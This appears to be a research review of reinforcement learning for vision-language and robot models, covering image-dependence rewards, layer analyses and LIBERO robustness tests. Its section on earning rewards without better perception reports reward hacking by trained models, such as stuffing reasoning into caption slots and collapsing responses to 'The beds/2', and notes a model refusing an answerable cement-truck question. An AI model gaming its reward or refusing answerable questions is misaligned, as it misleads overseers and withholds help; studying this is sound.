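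During training, chains of thought became less likely to support the answers that followed them, as judged by another language model, even on ordinary questions. A mismatch can be a good sign when the reasoning starts with a false statement. If it begins "the left side faces the camera" and the model correctly answers "right", something other than that text determined the answer, possibly the image. The open models that best resisted misleading text were also the least consistent. On ordinary questions there is no false text to overcome, so a mismatch only makes the reasoning a worse guide to the answer.

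### Which layers change

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for the changes inside the network. They call their method "Frankenstein-style" because it takes models apart and joins pieces of different ones together. They used three open model families for which the developers had published the model before extra training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning. Their three measures count different kinds of success:

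- *Vision* counts questions that the model answers correctly with the image and wrongly with a black one.
- *Vision-to-reasoning alignment* counts mathematics problems that it answers correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place.
- *Reasoning* counts text-only mathematics problems that it answers correctly.

These are the scores before and after the reinforcement learning stage, in per cent:

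| Model family | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only alignment rose in all three families. The vision score fell in two, but this drop is ambiguous. A model loses points on this measure when it starts to guess correctly when given a black image, even if it uses the real image as before.

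To locate the gains, Li and colleagues divided the network's layers into early, middle and late thirds, then built hybrids from the fine-tuned model and its reinforcement-trained successor. In every model family, the hybrid with early layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from its successor scored 3 to 5 points higher than the fine-tuned model on alignment and 1 to 4 points higher on reasoning. No other combination improved both measures so consistently. This hybrid's vision scores fell by 5 and 7 points in two families and rose by 2 in the third.

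They also repeated the training with one third of the layers frozen and concluded that updates to the late layers are necessary for the gains, but the results are less clear. With the late layers frozen, alignment still rose from 21% to 27%, compared with 29% in ordinary training, and reasoning rose from 26% to 34%, the same as in ordinary training. The hybrids are decent evidence that the later layers contain much of the change, but the frozen runs show that training the other layers can produce most of the gains.

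In all three families, the reasoning tokens attended more to the image after reinforcement learning, mainly in the middle and late layers. More attention to the image can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in the vision score.

### Agents that learn by acting

The training so far used a still image, a question and one reward. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four simulated environments, where the model receives a new image after each turn:

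- In FrozenLake it crosses a grid of slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes.
- In EzPoints it combines the numbers on two cards to make exactly 12.
- In Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares.
- In the navigation task it searches simulated rooms for an object, using a first-person camera.

The main reward came from completing the task, with small bonuses or penalties for things such as response format. Over 150 training steps, the success rate rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake, from 2% to 81% in EzPoints and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban.

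An agent can win more games without using images better, so the researchers also asked it questions about single images. It had to count the holes on a map, read a blurred card, count boxes, or name the object straight ahead. Training did not reward answers to these questions, but accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, improved from 42.2% to 51.9% at counting holes after training in FrozenLake.

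To locate the improvement, they trained small classifiers to recover the right answer from the model's internal states at 11 stages of training. In FrozenLake, accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% for the classifier that used the vision encoder's output, but rose from 81% to 92% for the one that used a middle layer of the language model. In Sokoban, accuracy likewise stayed between 21% and 24% for the encoder and rose from 48% to 64% for the middle layer. The answer became no easier to extract from the encoder's output, though the encoder may still have changed.

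Before training, a classifier could recover the number of holes from the model's middle layer 81% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 29% of the time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found a similar gap for recoloured objects. Much of the information was already inside the model, so there was room to improve simply by using it better.

Attention to the image rose slightly. The average attention an image token received, divided by the average for all tokens, went from 0.340 to 0.358. The same ratio for text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66, so the average text token still received more than seven times as much attention as the average image token.

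They tested whether such a shift could cause the improvement by adding a fixed bonus to the image's attention scores in the deeper half of the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake, from 82.2% to 83.3% in EzPoints and from 25.0% to 27.9% in Sokoban. On test sets of 180, 180 and 140 pictures, these gains amount to nine, two and four questions. Adding a bonus to the text's scores instead lowered accuracy in all three. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the gains are small, and Li and colleagues found a similar rise in attention in models trained on still images. Extra attention is therefore unlikely to explain how the interactive agents differ from those models.

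### Imitating experts instead

Zhang, Liao and colleagues also trained the same model to imitate 2,400 expert games in each environment. This did not improve its answers to the questions about single pictures. They infer that exploring and receiving feedback builds better visual grounding than imitation does.

Imitation should have taught the model something about the pictures, because the expert examples included written reasoning about obstacles such as nearby holes, and a model can't predict that text reliably without the map. The lack of any gain is therefore surprising, and may have come from the training setup. Imitation used a learning rate ten times higher than the one listed for reinforcement learning in three of the environments, which could have damaged the model's ability to answer other kinds of question. The amount of practice also differed. With 16 situations per step and eight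 attempts at each, 150 steps of reinforcement learning produce about 19,200 games, including many failures that no expert would have shown.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison that is fairer to imitation. It uses OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, to control a simulated arm that puts an object into a container. The version trained by imitation learned from about 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which adding more stopped helping. The version trained by reinforcement learning received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it.

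GRPO did poorly here, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm, consistently did better. PPO trains an extra part of the network to estimate how much reward is still likely from the current situation, then judges each action against that estimate instead of against a group of other attempts. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's comparisons become unstable when every action changes what happens next. This doesn't fit easily with GRPO's success in the four simulated environments, although a robot arm needs many more small movements than a game of FrozenLake.

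The two versions did about equally well under the training conditions. With unfamiliar objects and tables, the PPO version did 42.6% better. The advantage depended on what had changed:

| Change at test time | Reinforcement learning compared with imitation |
|---|---|
| New table, added textures or image noise | About equal |
| Unfamiliar objects | Better |
| New starting positions of objects or arm | Much better |
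| Object moved during the task | Much better |

The last row resembles the test of moving the bottle to see whether the arm follows. The imitating policy often carried on when it was in the wrong place, while the reinforcement-trained policy recovered. The demonstrations came from a planning program that made no such mistakes, so they contained no examples of recovery. The reinforcement-trained policy had made many mistakes during training, which also covered a wider range of positions.

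That explanation concerns the policy's experience more than its vision. A policy may locate the moved object correctly and still not have learned how to turn back. The equal results with new tables and image noise also suggest that reinforcement learning did not make the policy's vision more robust. The study covers one simulated task, but like the work on FrozenLake, it suggests that the gains come from how the model uses visual information rather than from better recognition.

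### Whether the reward can be earned without looking

The results could differ because only some of the rewards require using the image. PMC-VQA rewards a model for knowing which answers are common, but a memorised answer earns little in EzPoints. If the cards run from 2 to 10, seven different pairs can make 12, so an agent that always played the same pair would win about one game in seven if all pairs were equally common. The trained agent won 81% of its games, so it must have used the cards.

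The untrained model's accuracy without images gives a rough idea of how easily it can earn the reward blind. The last row of this table comes from an experiment with artificial scenes in *Same Reward, Different Skills*.

| Training task | Model | Accuracy without images, before training | What researchers measured | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | Answers that change with a swapped medical image | 48.2% → 39.8% |
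| Geometry3K | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | Finding a named point | 45.5% → 47.3% |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-VL-4B | Not reported | Counting holes | 42.2% → 51.9% |
| Artificial scenes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.3% | Finding a described point | 42.5% → 87.5% |

The rows fall in the order this explanation predicts, but they also differ in model, subject, length of training and measure. Counting holes is close to what an agent practises in FrozenLake, whereas geometry problems don't train a model to find a named point. Swapping a medical image tests something different again. These four results alone are not enough to tell which difference matters.

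*Same Reward, Different Skills* comes much closer, because it changes only what the model needs in order to earn the reward. Each scene is a plot of labelled points, with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one picture the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in its twin at (6, −1), so the same question has the answers −1 and 6. The researchers trained the 7B model with ordinary GRPO in three ways, using the same questions and the same reward for a correct, properly formatted answer. They then tested all three versions with real images on scenes more crowded than any in training:

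| Training input | Gain at finding a described point after 30 steps |
|---|---|
| Image | About 32 points |
| Grey image | Almost none |
| Image and a caption from which the model can work out the answer | 12 points |

The grey images alone would be inconclusive, because the model's failure could simply mean that no effective training took place. A model that guesses right 0.3% of the time gets a correct response in only about 1.5% of groups of five, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

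The version with captions rules out that objection. The model had the same images as the first version and earned nearly the full reward, but it gained less than half as much, presumably because it could get the answer from the text. When the reward required using the image, the same algorithm that had done so little to improve finding points in geometry produced large gains. The researchers had frozen the vision encoder, so all of the improvement came from how the language model used the same visual tokens, much as the classifier results suggested for FrozenLake.

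There is now good evidence that the need to look makes the difference for artificial still images like these. Coordinate plots are far simpler than photographs or X-rays, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment in an interactive environment. Zhang, Liao and colleagues do not report training an agent on blank screens, so we do not know how many games an agent could win without the pictures, or whether it would also improve at counting holes. Their agents also differ from the question-answering models in that they act over several turns and receive new images that depend on their own mistakes.

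The need to use the camera also can't explain the robot results by itself. Both versions needed it to do well in training, because the object's position varied in the demonstrations too, but only the version trained with reinforcement learning coped when the object moved.

A blank-screen agent in FrozenLake might win too rarely to learn much, which is the same weakness the grey images have. A more informative experiment would reward two agents identically but give one only a picture of the map and the other the same picture with a written list of the holes. If both won equally often but only the first became better at counting holes, the need to look at the picture would explain the gain in interactive environments as well.

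## Rewards and training data meant to make reasoning models use the image

If a model can get its reward from the text alone, training does little to make it use the image. Researchers have tried to change this by removing training questions that a model can answer without the image, or by adding a reward term meant to depend on the image. Most of these methods resemble HINT and SCR, two older visual question answering methods that direct the model to relevant image regions. This is a reason for caution, because HINT and SCR gained eight or nine points whether the regions were relevant or random.

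### Training only on questions that need the video

The simplest approach is to filter the data. In *Watch Before You Answer*, researchers dropped the training questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly without the pictures or videos, which left 181,710 questions, or 69.1%. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on three video benchmarks, in per cent:

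| Frames per video | Base model | Imitation only | Video-R1 (all questions) | Filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

The main reported result is a gain of up to 6.2 points over training on all the questions, but the comparison is with Video-R1, an existing model that had first learned to imitate written reasoning. Imitation alone lowered the average score by two to four points, so it may explain much of the gap. The gain of about two points over the base model is more reliable, though it combines the effects of the training and the filter. Training the same model in the same way on 181,710 randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects.

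VQA v2, an older dataset with a similar aim, paired each question with a second photograph that had a different answer. Filtering instead removes the questions that a model answers correctly without seeing the image. Suppose such a model answers "yellow" to 100 questions about the color of a banana and is right on 80. The filter removes those 80 and keeps the other 20, for which "yellow" is always wrong. A model trained on what remains could learn to avoid the obvious answer, as models did on VQA-CP.

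There is no sign that the model merely exchanged one prior for another. If it had, it should have gained on questions that need the video and lost on the rest. At 16 frames, it gained 2.3 points on the questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer without the video and 2.2 points overall. At 64 frames, it gained 1.6 points on those questions and 2.3 points overall.

### Describing the image before reasoning

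Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, found that GRPO taught a small model to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions. They therefore required a description of the image first, then the reasoning, then the answer. The reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.1 × caption reward

The caption reward is 1 if the model's language component correctly answers the question from the description alone, and 0 otherwise.

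They tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the first two benchmarks in the table they trained on questions about charts, and for the last two on questions about everyday photographs. Scores are in per cent:

| Benchmark | No training | GRPO | GRPO with a description first | The same, with the caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
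| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

The order of work produced 60% to 70% of the gain over GRPO, and the caption reward added only about two points.

GVQA had also separated recognising what is in the picture from choosing an answer. But its recognition component received only a few words from the question, while Visionary-R1 has the whole question from the start and can still use the image after writing the description. It may have little need to do so, since Osaka and colleagues found that a model stopped depending on the image once it had written down the facts it needed. Writing a description first could therefore help the model use more of the picture but make any early misreading harder to correct.

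### Testing perception during the reasoning

Tian and colleagues, who attribute late errors to visual forgetting, designed VAPO (Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization) to reward perception throughout the chain of thought. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives the image without the question and writes ten true and ten false claims about it. For a photograph of a bus on a trailer, one true claim gives the number on the back of the bus.
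2. The model being trained answers the question five times, with written reasoning.
3. The training program cuts each response at 20 random points and adds a claim after each cut. The model judges the claim with "yes" or "no".
4. The program combines these judgements into a perception reward:

R(perception) = Σ w(k) × s(k) ÷ Σ w(k), where w(k) = e^(1.5 × position)

Here s(k) is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and position runs from 0 at the start of the response to 1 at the end. A judgement at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The program adds 0.1 × R(perception) to the usual reward only if the final answer is right.

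The judgements only supply a score, which is used to train the reasoning, so training favours reasoning after which the model can still judge claims about the picture. On ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 46.3% before training, 51.5% after GRPO and 55.9% after VAPO. On six benchmarks, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 64.9% after GRPO and 68.8% after VAPO.

Like HINT, VAPO adds supervision about the image. HINT specified which region should matter for the answer, while VAPO checks facts that may be unrelated to the question and leaves the model to find them in the image.

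### Rewarding dependence on the picture

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and classed 67% as perception errors. Their method, PAPO, hides a large share of the image, for example 60% of its patches, and compares the model's probability for the same response in both conditions:

r = P(response | question, image) ÷ P(response | question, masked image)

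It then adds a multiple of r − ln r − 1 to what GRPO maximises. If a response has a probability of 0.4 with the full image and 0.1 with the masked one, r is 4 and the term is 1.61. If masking changes nothing, r is 1 and the term is zero. If masking makes the response four times as likely, r is 0.25 and the term is 0.64. The term therefore rewards any change in the response's probability, although it rewards the intended decrease more than an increase by the same factor.

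PAPO raised the 3B model's average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% and the 7B model's from 58.8% to 61.7%. (The paper's figures of 4.4% to 17.5% are relative gains.) About three-fifths of the 7B model's gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Its average gain on the other eight tests was 1.3 points.

RUBi and learned-mixin also compared predictions with and without the image, using a question-only branch to reduce what the model learned from examples that could be answered from the question alone. PAPO instead compares two outputs of the same model, and its term applies to wrong responses as well as right ones. The term also rewards dependence on the image as a whole, so a model that answers "tennis" because of a racket in the corner would score well even if the question is about the football pitch behind it.

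*Evidence-RL* (2026) addresses this by testing one region at a time. The method takes a box around an object that the question is about and replaces the image features inside it with the average of the neighbouring features. It then measures how much support the model's answer loses:

s(region) = ln P(answer | image, question) − ln P(answer | image without the region, question)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.6 to 0.15, s is 1.39. The method repeats this for three other regions of the same size and computes

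m = tanh[(s(object) − mean of the others) ÷ standard deviation of the others]

Hiding any part of an image may disturb a model, and the other regions show how much of the loss is due to that alone. The reward is then

R = correctness × ½[1 + tanh(m ÷ 0.2)] + 0.1 × m

A correct answer keeps nearly its full reward when m is close to 1, half when m is 0, and about an eighth when m is −0.2 (ignoring the small last term). In one example, two responses gave the correct number of wheels on an unusual car. The one that assumed two at the front and two at the back received 0.11, and the one that described the actual arrangement received 0.78.

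Like *Evidence-RL*, HINT made the correct answer more sensitive to a relevant region. HINT used records of where people had looked for each question, while *Evidence-RL* uses ordinary object boxes and compares them with other regions during training.

The average gain on nine benchmarks ranged from 1.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, but the larger figure is doubtful. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 62.5%, eight points below the older Qwen3-VL-8B, so a problem such as answer formatting may have lowered its scores. Its baseline score on the VLMsAreBlind test, 46.44%, is identical to the one listed for the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B and may be a copying error. The three other training methods that the researchers tried on Qwen3.5-9B all gave about 70% or more on that test.

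### Rewarding keywords and attention

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, reward what the model writes and where its attention goes during its own reasoning, without inserting any claims. They used a larger model to list visible features of each training image and to draw boxes around the evidence for the answer, then checked the results by hand. The reward is

R = accuracy + keywords + memory + region

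The keyword term rises with the number of listed words that appear in the response, and gives more credit to words that appear late. The region term is the share of the image's attention that falls inside the boxes, with later tokens weighted more. The memory term is

memory = 1 + (attention to the image at the end − attention to the image at the start)

On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 54.8% after training for accuracy alone and 57.6% after training with all the terms. Removing the region term lowered the average by 2.0 points, removing the keyword term lowered it by 1.7, and removing the memory term lowered it by 1.1.

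The region term resembles an earlier method, used before HINT, that trained attention on human records. That method did not reduce language bias because later layers could disregard what the attention had picked out. The same objection applies here, even though a long response gives the model many chances to return to the image. Tian and colleagues tried replacing their claims with a reward for attention to the image, which averaged 51.8% on six benchmarks, barely above GRPO's 51.6% and well below VAPO's 56.0%. However, they did not specify where in the image the attention should go, and that may matter.

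### Contrastive decoding and its sham versions

Contrastive decoding shows how a method can raise scores for reasons unrelated to its purpose. It involves no training. In its visual form, the model scores each possible next token once with the picture and once with a distorted copy, and the program combines the two:

new score = (1 + α) × score(picture) − α × score(distorted picture)

The distorted copy is expected to bring out the model's prior, so subtracting the scores it produces should leave what the picture contributed. This is similar to using a question-only model, but it is done while the model answers.

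Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, re-examined contrastive decoding on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

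The distorted pictures mostly made the model answer "no" instead of bringing out imaginary objects, so subtracting their scores pushes the result towards "yes". Suppose "yes" scores 0.5 below "no" with the real picture and 2 below it with the distorted one. With α = 1, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" becomes 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1, so the answer changes to "yes" whether or not the object is there.

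Yin and colleagues then built sham methods that could not improve perception. One added the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and another changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. Both raised scores about as much as contrastive decoding did.

They traced another part of the reported gains to an additional rule that removes unlikely tokens. In their example, the model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time, but once the rule removes "yes", the answer is always right. In experiments that sampled answers, this rule alone produced nearly all of the gain. Choosing the most likely answer would have had the same effect.

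*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) extends the criticism to free-form text. The contrastive adjustment raised the probability of words for absent objects as often as it lowered it, and replacing the adjustment with random noise left benchmark scores unchanged or improved them.

### Irrelevant claims and random regions

VAPO has come closest to passing controls of this kind. Tian and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples with different sorts of claim and averaged the scores on six benchmarks:

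| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0 |
| Claims that need knowledge or logic more than vision | 49.8 |
| Visual claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| Visual claims written without the question | 52.5 |

The second row has less than a quarter of the last row's gain, so judging just any claim is not enough. Turning the claims into extra training questions also did little, raising the GRPO average to 49.3%, while VAPO reached 51.0% with the same five claims per image. This is much better evidence than there was for HINT and SCR. Tian and colleagues do not report a run that marks the true and false claims at random, which would show whether the content of the reward matters or whether the extra variation is enough.

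Another of their experiments fits less well with their explanation that VAPO works by preventing the model from forgetting the image late in its reasoning. Placing all the checks in the first 60% of the response gave 51.8%, compared with 52.4% for the last 60%. If the explanation were correct, the early checks should have helped much less. VAPO may improve perception generally, with little specific effect on forgetting.

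For PAPO, Wang and colleagues compared hiding random patches with hiding the patches that a separate vision network picked out as most prominent. Random patches worked better. Random regions had also matched real guidance in HINT, but the PAPO result does not show the same failure, because a random mask covering 60% of the picture usually hides part of what matters to the question, and the most prominent object may not be the one the question is about.

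*Evidence-RL* uses random boxes to test only the signal. The average value of m was 0.268 with the proper object box and 0.015 with a random object's box, so the measure does respond to the choice of region, though not reliably for any single question. On counting questions, hiding the proper box reduced support for the answer more than hiding other regions did in only 63.4% of cases. Shrestha and colleagues revealed the problem with HINT by training whole models with irrelevant regions. The equivalent test here would be a full training run with random boxes. This control is even more important for Remember-R1, because its region term is so close to the older methods, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

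*Evidence-RL*, a paper by other researchers, retested a public PAPO model and found an average gain of 2.6 points over its base, close to the original result. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with PAPO, it fell into repetitive loops and its average score dropped by 21 points. They also list a "VAPO-Thinker-7B" that scored 1.1 points below its base. It scored 51.1% on MathVista, while Tian and colleagues report 75.6% for their model of that name. However, *Evidence-RL* cites an unrelated method also called VAPO, so it is unclear which model got the lower score.

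### Earning the reward without better perception

Several of these rewards visibly failed during development. For example, when Xia and colleagues used a small penalty for drift from the starting model, their model put a short piece of reasoning where the description should have been and left the reasoning part empty. They instructed the language component that judges descriptions to reject any text containing explanations or answers. They also started with a larger penalty and gradually reduced it, which largely fixed the problem. Visionary-R1 scored 64.6% on MathVista with this schedule and at most 60.9% without it.

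The caption reward can also give credit for guesses, which that filter does not prevent. If the description is "a banana on a table" and the question asks for the banana's colour, the language component can guess "yellow", and the description earns the reward without mentioning colour. Subtracting the score the language component gets without any description would remove the credit for such guesses.

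PAPO's term has no upper limit, and a model can increase it by making its predictions for masked images worse instead of improving those for full ones. Wang and colleagues found that training could collapse in this way, with predictions becoming more scattered for both masked and full images. They added a penalty on scattered predictions, which stabilised their runs. The loops in Qwen3.5-9B suggest that this penalty does not work for every model.

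A model could easily earn the rewards in Remember-R1 in unintended ways, though Chen and colleagues do not describe this happening. It could list the keywords at the end of its response, where they earn the most. It could also raise the memory term by using the image less at the start. If attention to the image falls from 0.30 to 0.10 over a response, the term is 0.80, but if attention is 0.10 throughout, the term is 1.00. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model pays more attention to the image late in a response than the base model does, so reducing early attention was probably not the main source of the gain.

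VAPO requires the final answer to be right, which guards against a model cutting its reasoning short to keep its judgements accurate. Relaxing this requirement during training made almost no difference (52.3% compared with 52.5%), so either the risk was small or the training was too short for the problem to appear.

The clearest case is a variant of *Evidence-RL* that averaged the dependence on the object over every token of the reasoning. The model raised the average by dropping words that did not depend on the picture. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens, from 49.3 in the standard version, and a typical response was "The beds/2". It earned a higher training reward than the standard version, but its average gain on the nine benchmarks was slightly smaller, at 10.6 points compared with 11.3. Careful visual reasoning in words therefore can't have contributed much to the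 gains on these tests, though the answers themselves may have come to depend more on the image.

Training can also make a model depend too much on the image. One test question asks for the mass of a cement truck but comes with a blank picture. The base model correctly chose 20 tons. After training with the region reward, the model replied that it could not determine the mass from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour. Refusing would be right if the question were about the colour of a particular truck, but a truck's usual weight is general knowledge, and a model that has that knowledge should be able to answer.

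## Robot policies that reach for where an object used to be

A robot arm can pick up a carton of milk without locating it if the milk always stands in the same place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models when the requested item was no longer always in the same place. They picked five tasks from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. In each, the arm has to put a grocery item in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed, rather than whether the task succeeded, and counted a first close on the requested item as a *reach*.

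The first test swaps the positions of the requested item, such as butter, and another object, but keeps the instruction the same. A policy that uses the camera to find the butter reaches for its new position, while one that has memorised where the butter stood in training reaches for the old position and grasps whatever is there now.

An arm that returns to the old position could be relying on the familiar scene or on the word "butter". The second test separates these cues by keeping the scene the same but naming a different item. Suppose every demonstration in a scene picked up the butter, and the instruction now asks for the soup. The soup is on the table, but not where it stood in the demonstrations that picked it up. If the gripper closes at the butter's position, the policy has used a scene shortcut. If it closes at the soup's old position, the policy has used an instruction shortcut.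 If it reaches the soup, the policy has found it in the current image.

The table gives numbers of episodes. The few that it leaves out ended elsewhere.

| Model | Episodes per test | Item moved: closed at its old place | Item moved: closed on the item | New item named: closed at the scene's usual target | New item named: closed at that item's old place | New item named: closed on that item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
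| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

When the item moved, five of the models closed the gripper at its old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the item itself. When the instruction named a different item, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still carried out the scene's usual task, and SmolVLA mostly did too. The three π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, responded to the new name but went to where that item had stood in training.

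Only π0.5 ever reached a moved item. In 14 of its 42 reaches, the item was in a position that other tasks had used in training, so a remembered position could explain those reaches too. The comparison uses five tasks with only two training positions between them, which makes remembered positions easy to identify but also unusually easy to learn.

### Why ordinary LIBERO scores stayed high

The LIBERO benchmark has four groups of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. They built a harder version that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task or the surroundings.

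Policies that scored above 90% on the ordinary tasks nearly all failed once the objects were moved. On the rearranged Goal tasks, π0.5 scored 38%, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Zhou and colleagues also show individual runs with the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on nothing where the bottle used to be. The arm made nearly the same movement even when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". These runs are illustrations without success counts, but Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in systematic tests.

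*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, while starting the arm in a different pose lowered it to 37.2%. The smaller drop from rewording is weak evidence that the model copes well with language, because a policy that makes little use of its instruction would also tolerate rewording. A blank instruction left the model's success on the Object tasks almost unchanged. When the instruction asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the soup.

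The same policies do depend on their cameras, since success was close to zero when black images replaced both camera views. Adding distracting objects did little harm to several models, but moving the target did a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the objects' positions instead of what the objects are. Their test doesn't quite establish that, because a policy could recognise the soup and still go to the wrong place.

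Newer policies score much higher on LIBERO-Plus overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5, and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. π0 had scored 6.6% under that change a year earlier. The paper also reports that large rearrangements of the scene remain unsolved. A policy can have this weakness and still score well on average. Zhang and colleagues measured 85.8% for π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus layout changes, many of which only add objects or move the target a little, but 16.6% on the Object tasks of LIBERO-PRO after the swap.

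### Attention on the object, gripper at the old place

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the policies could locate the object at all by measuring how much attention the tokens of its name give to each part of the camera image. In π0.5, this attention followed the object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the image, but only 1.3 times as much when the instruction named something else. In the other four models they measured, including π0, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5.

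The difference arose before any training on LIBERO. All three π models started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also follows a moved object. After the first round of robot training, π0.5's attention still followed the object, but the other two models' attention no longer did. Those two could therefore be failing to perceive where the object is now, although their arms go to the same wrong place as π0.5's.

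To test whether this information guides the arm, the researchers blocked parts of the network. In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes:

1. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movement then draw on those image tokens.
2. In the *direct pathway*, the movement tokens draw on the instruction itself, without going through the image.

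They set the relevant attention to zero in every layer and repeated the test with the swapped items. These are the results for 200 episodes in each condition:

| Blocked in π0.5 | Reaches | Closes at the old place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The third row has more tasks than reaches because the count of reaches excludes the two tasks in which the moved item stood on another training spot. Blocking the grounding pathway removed every reach, so π0.5 had been using information from the image. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches, so that pathway had been pulling the arm away. Blocking both removed the extra reaches, which rules out that any disturbance of the network would have helped.

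Another experiment gives clearer evidence of what the direct pathway carries. The researchers left the image tokens with the correct instruction, "pick up the orange juice", and gave the movement tokens an instruction for a different item. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where that other item had been during training, a place where it never closed otherwise. They tried this on only two tasks, but the result is hard to explain unless the words themselves are tied to a place.

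The instruction shortcut explains only part of why π0.5 reaches for the old place. With both pathways blocked, the instruction could no longer affect the movement, yet the gripper closed at the old place in 86 of 200 episodes. The scene must account for many of those, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the image itself may lead the arm there. Removing a shortcut helps only if the network has something better to use instead. In π0, blocking the direct pathway changed nothing, and the gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes.

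### Guidance from the two pathways

Zhang and colleagues turned the blocking experiment into a way to correct π0.5 while it runs, without any training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in ten small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment. Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), computes v three times, once normally and once with each pathway blocked:

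grounding effect = v − v(main-camera image tokens cannot use the object names)

direct effect = v − v(movement tokens cannot use the instruction)

new v = v + a × grounding effect − b × direct effect

They set a to 5 and b to 1. In a simple case, suppose positive numbers point towards the butter's new position and negative ones towards its old position. If v is −0.2, the arm is heading for the old position. Without the object names in the image tokens, v would be −0.3, so the grounding effect is +0.1. Without the direct pathway, v would be +0.1, so the direct effect is −0.3. The new velocity is −0.2 + 5 × 0.1 − 1 × (−0.3) = +0.6, which sends the arm to the butter.

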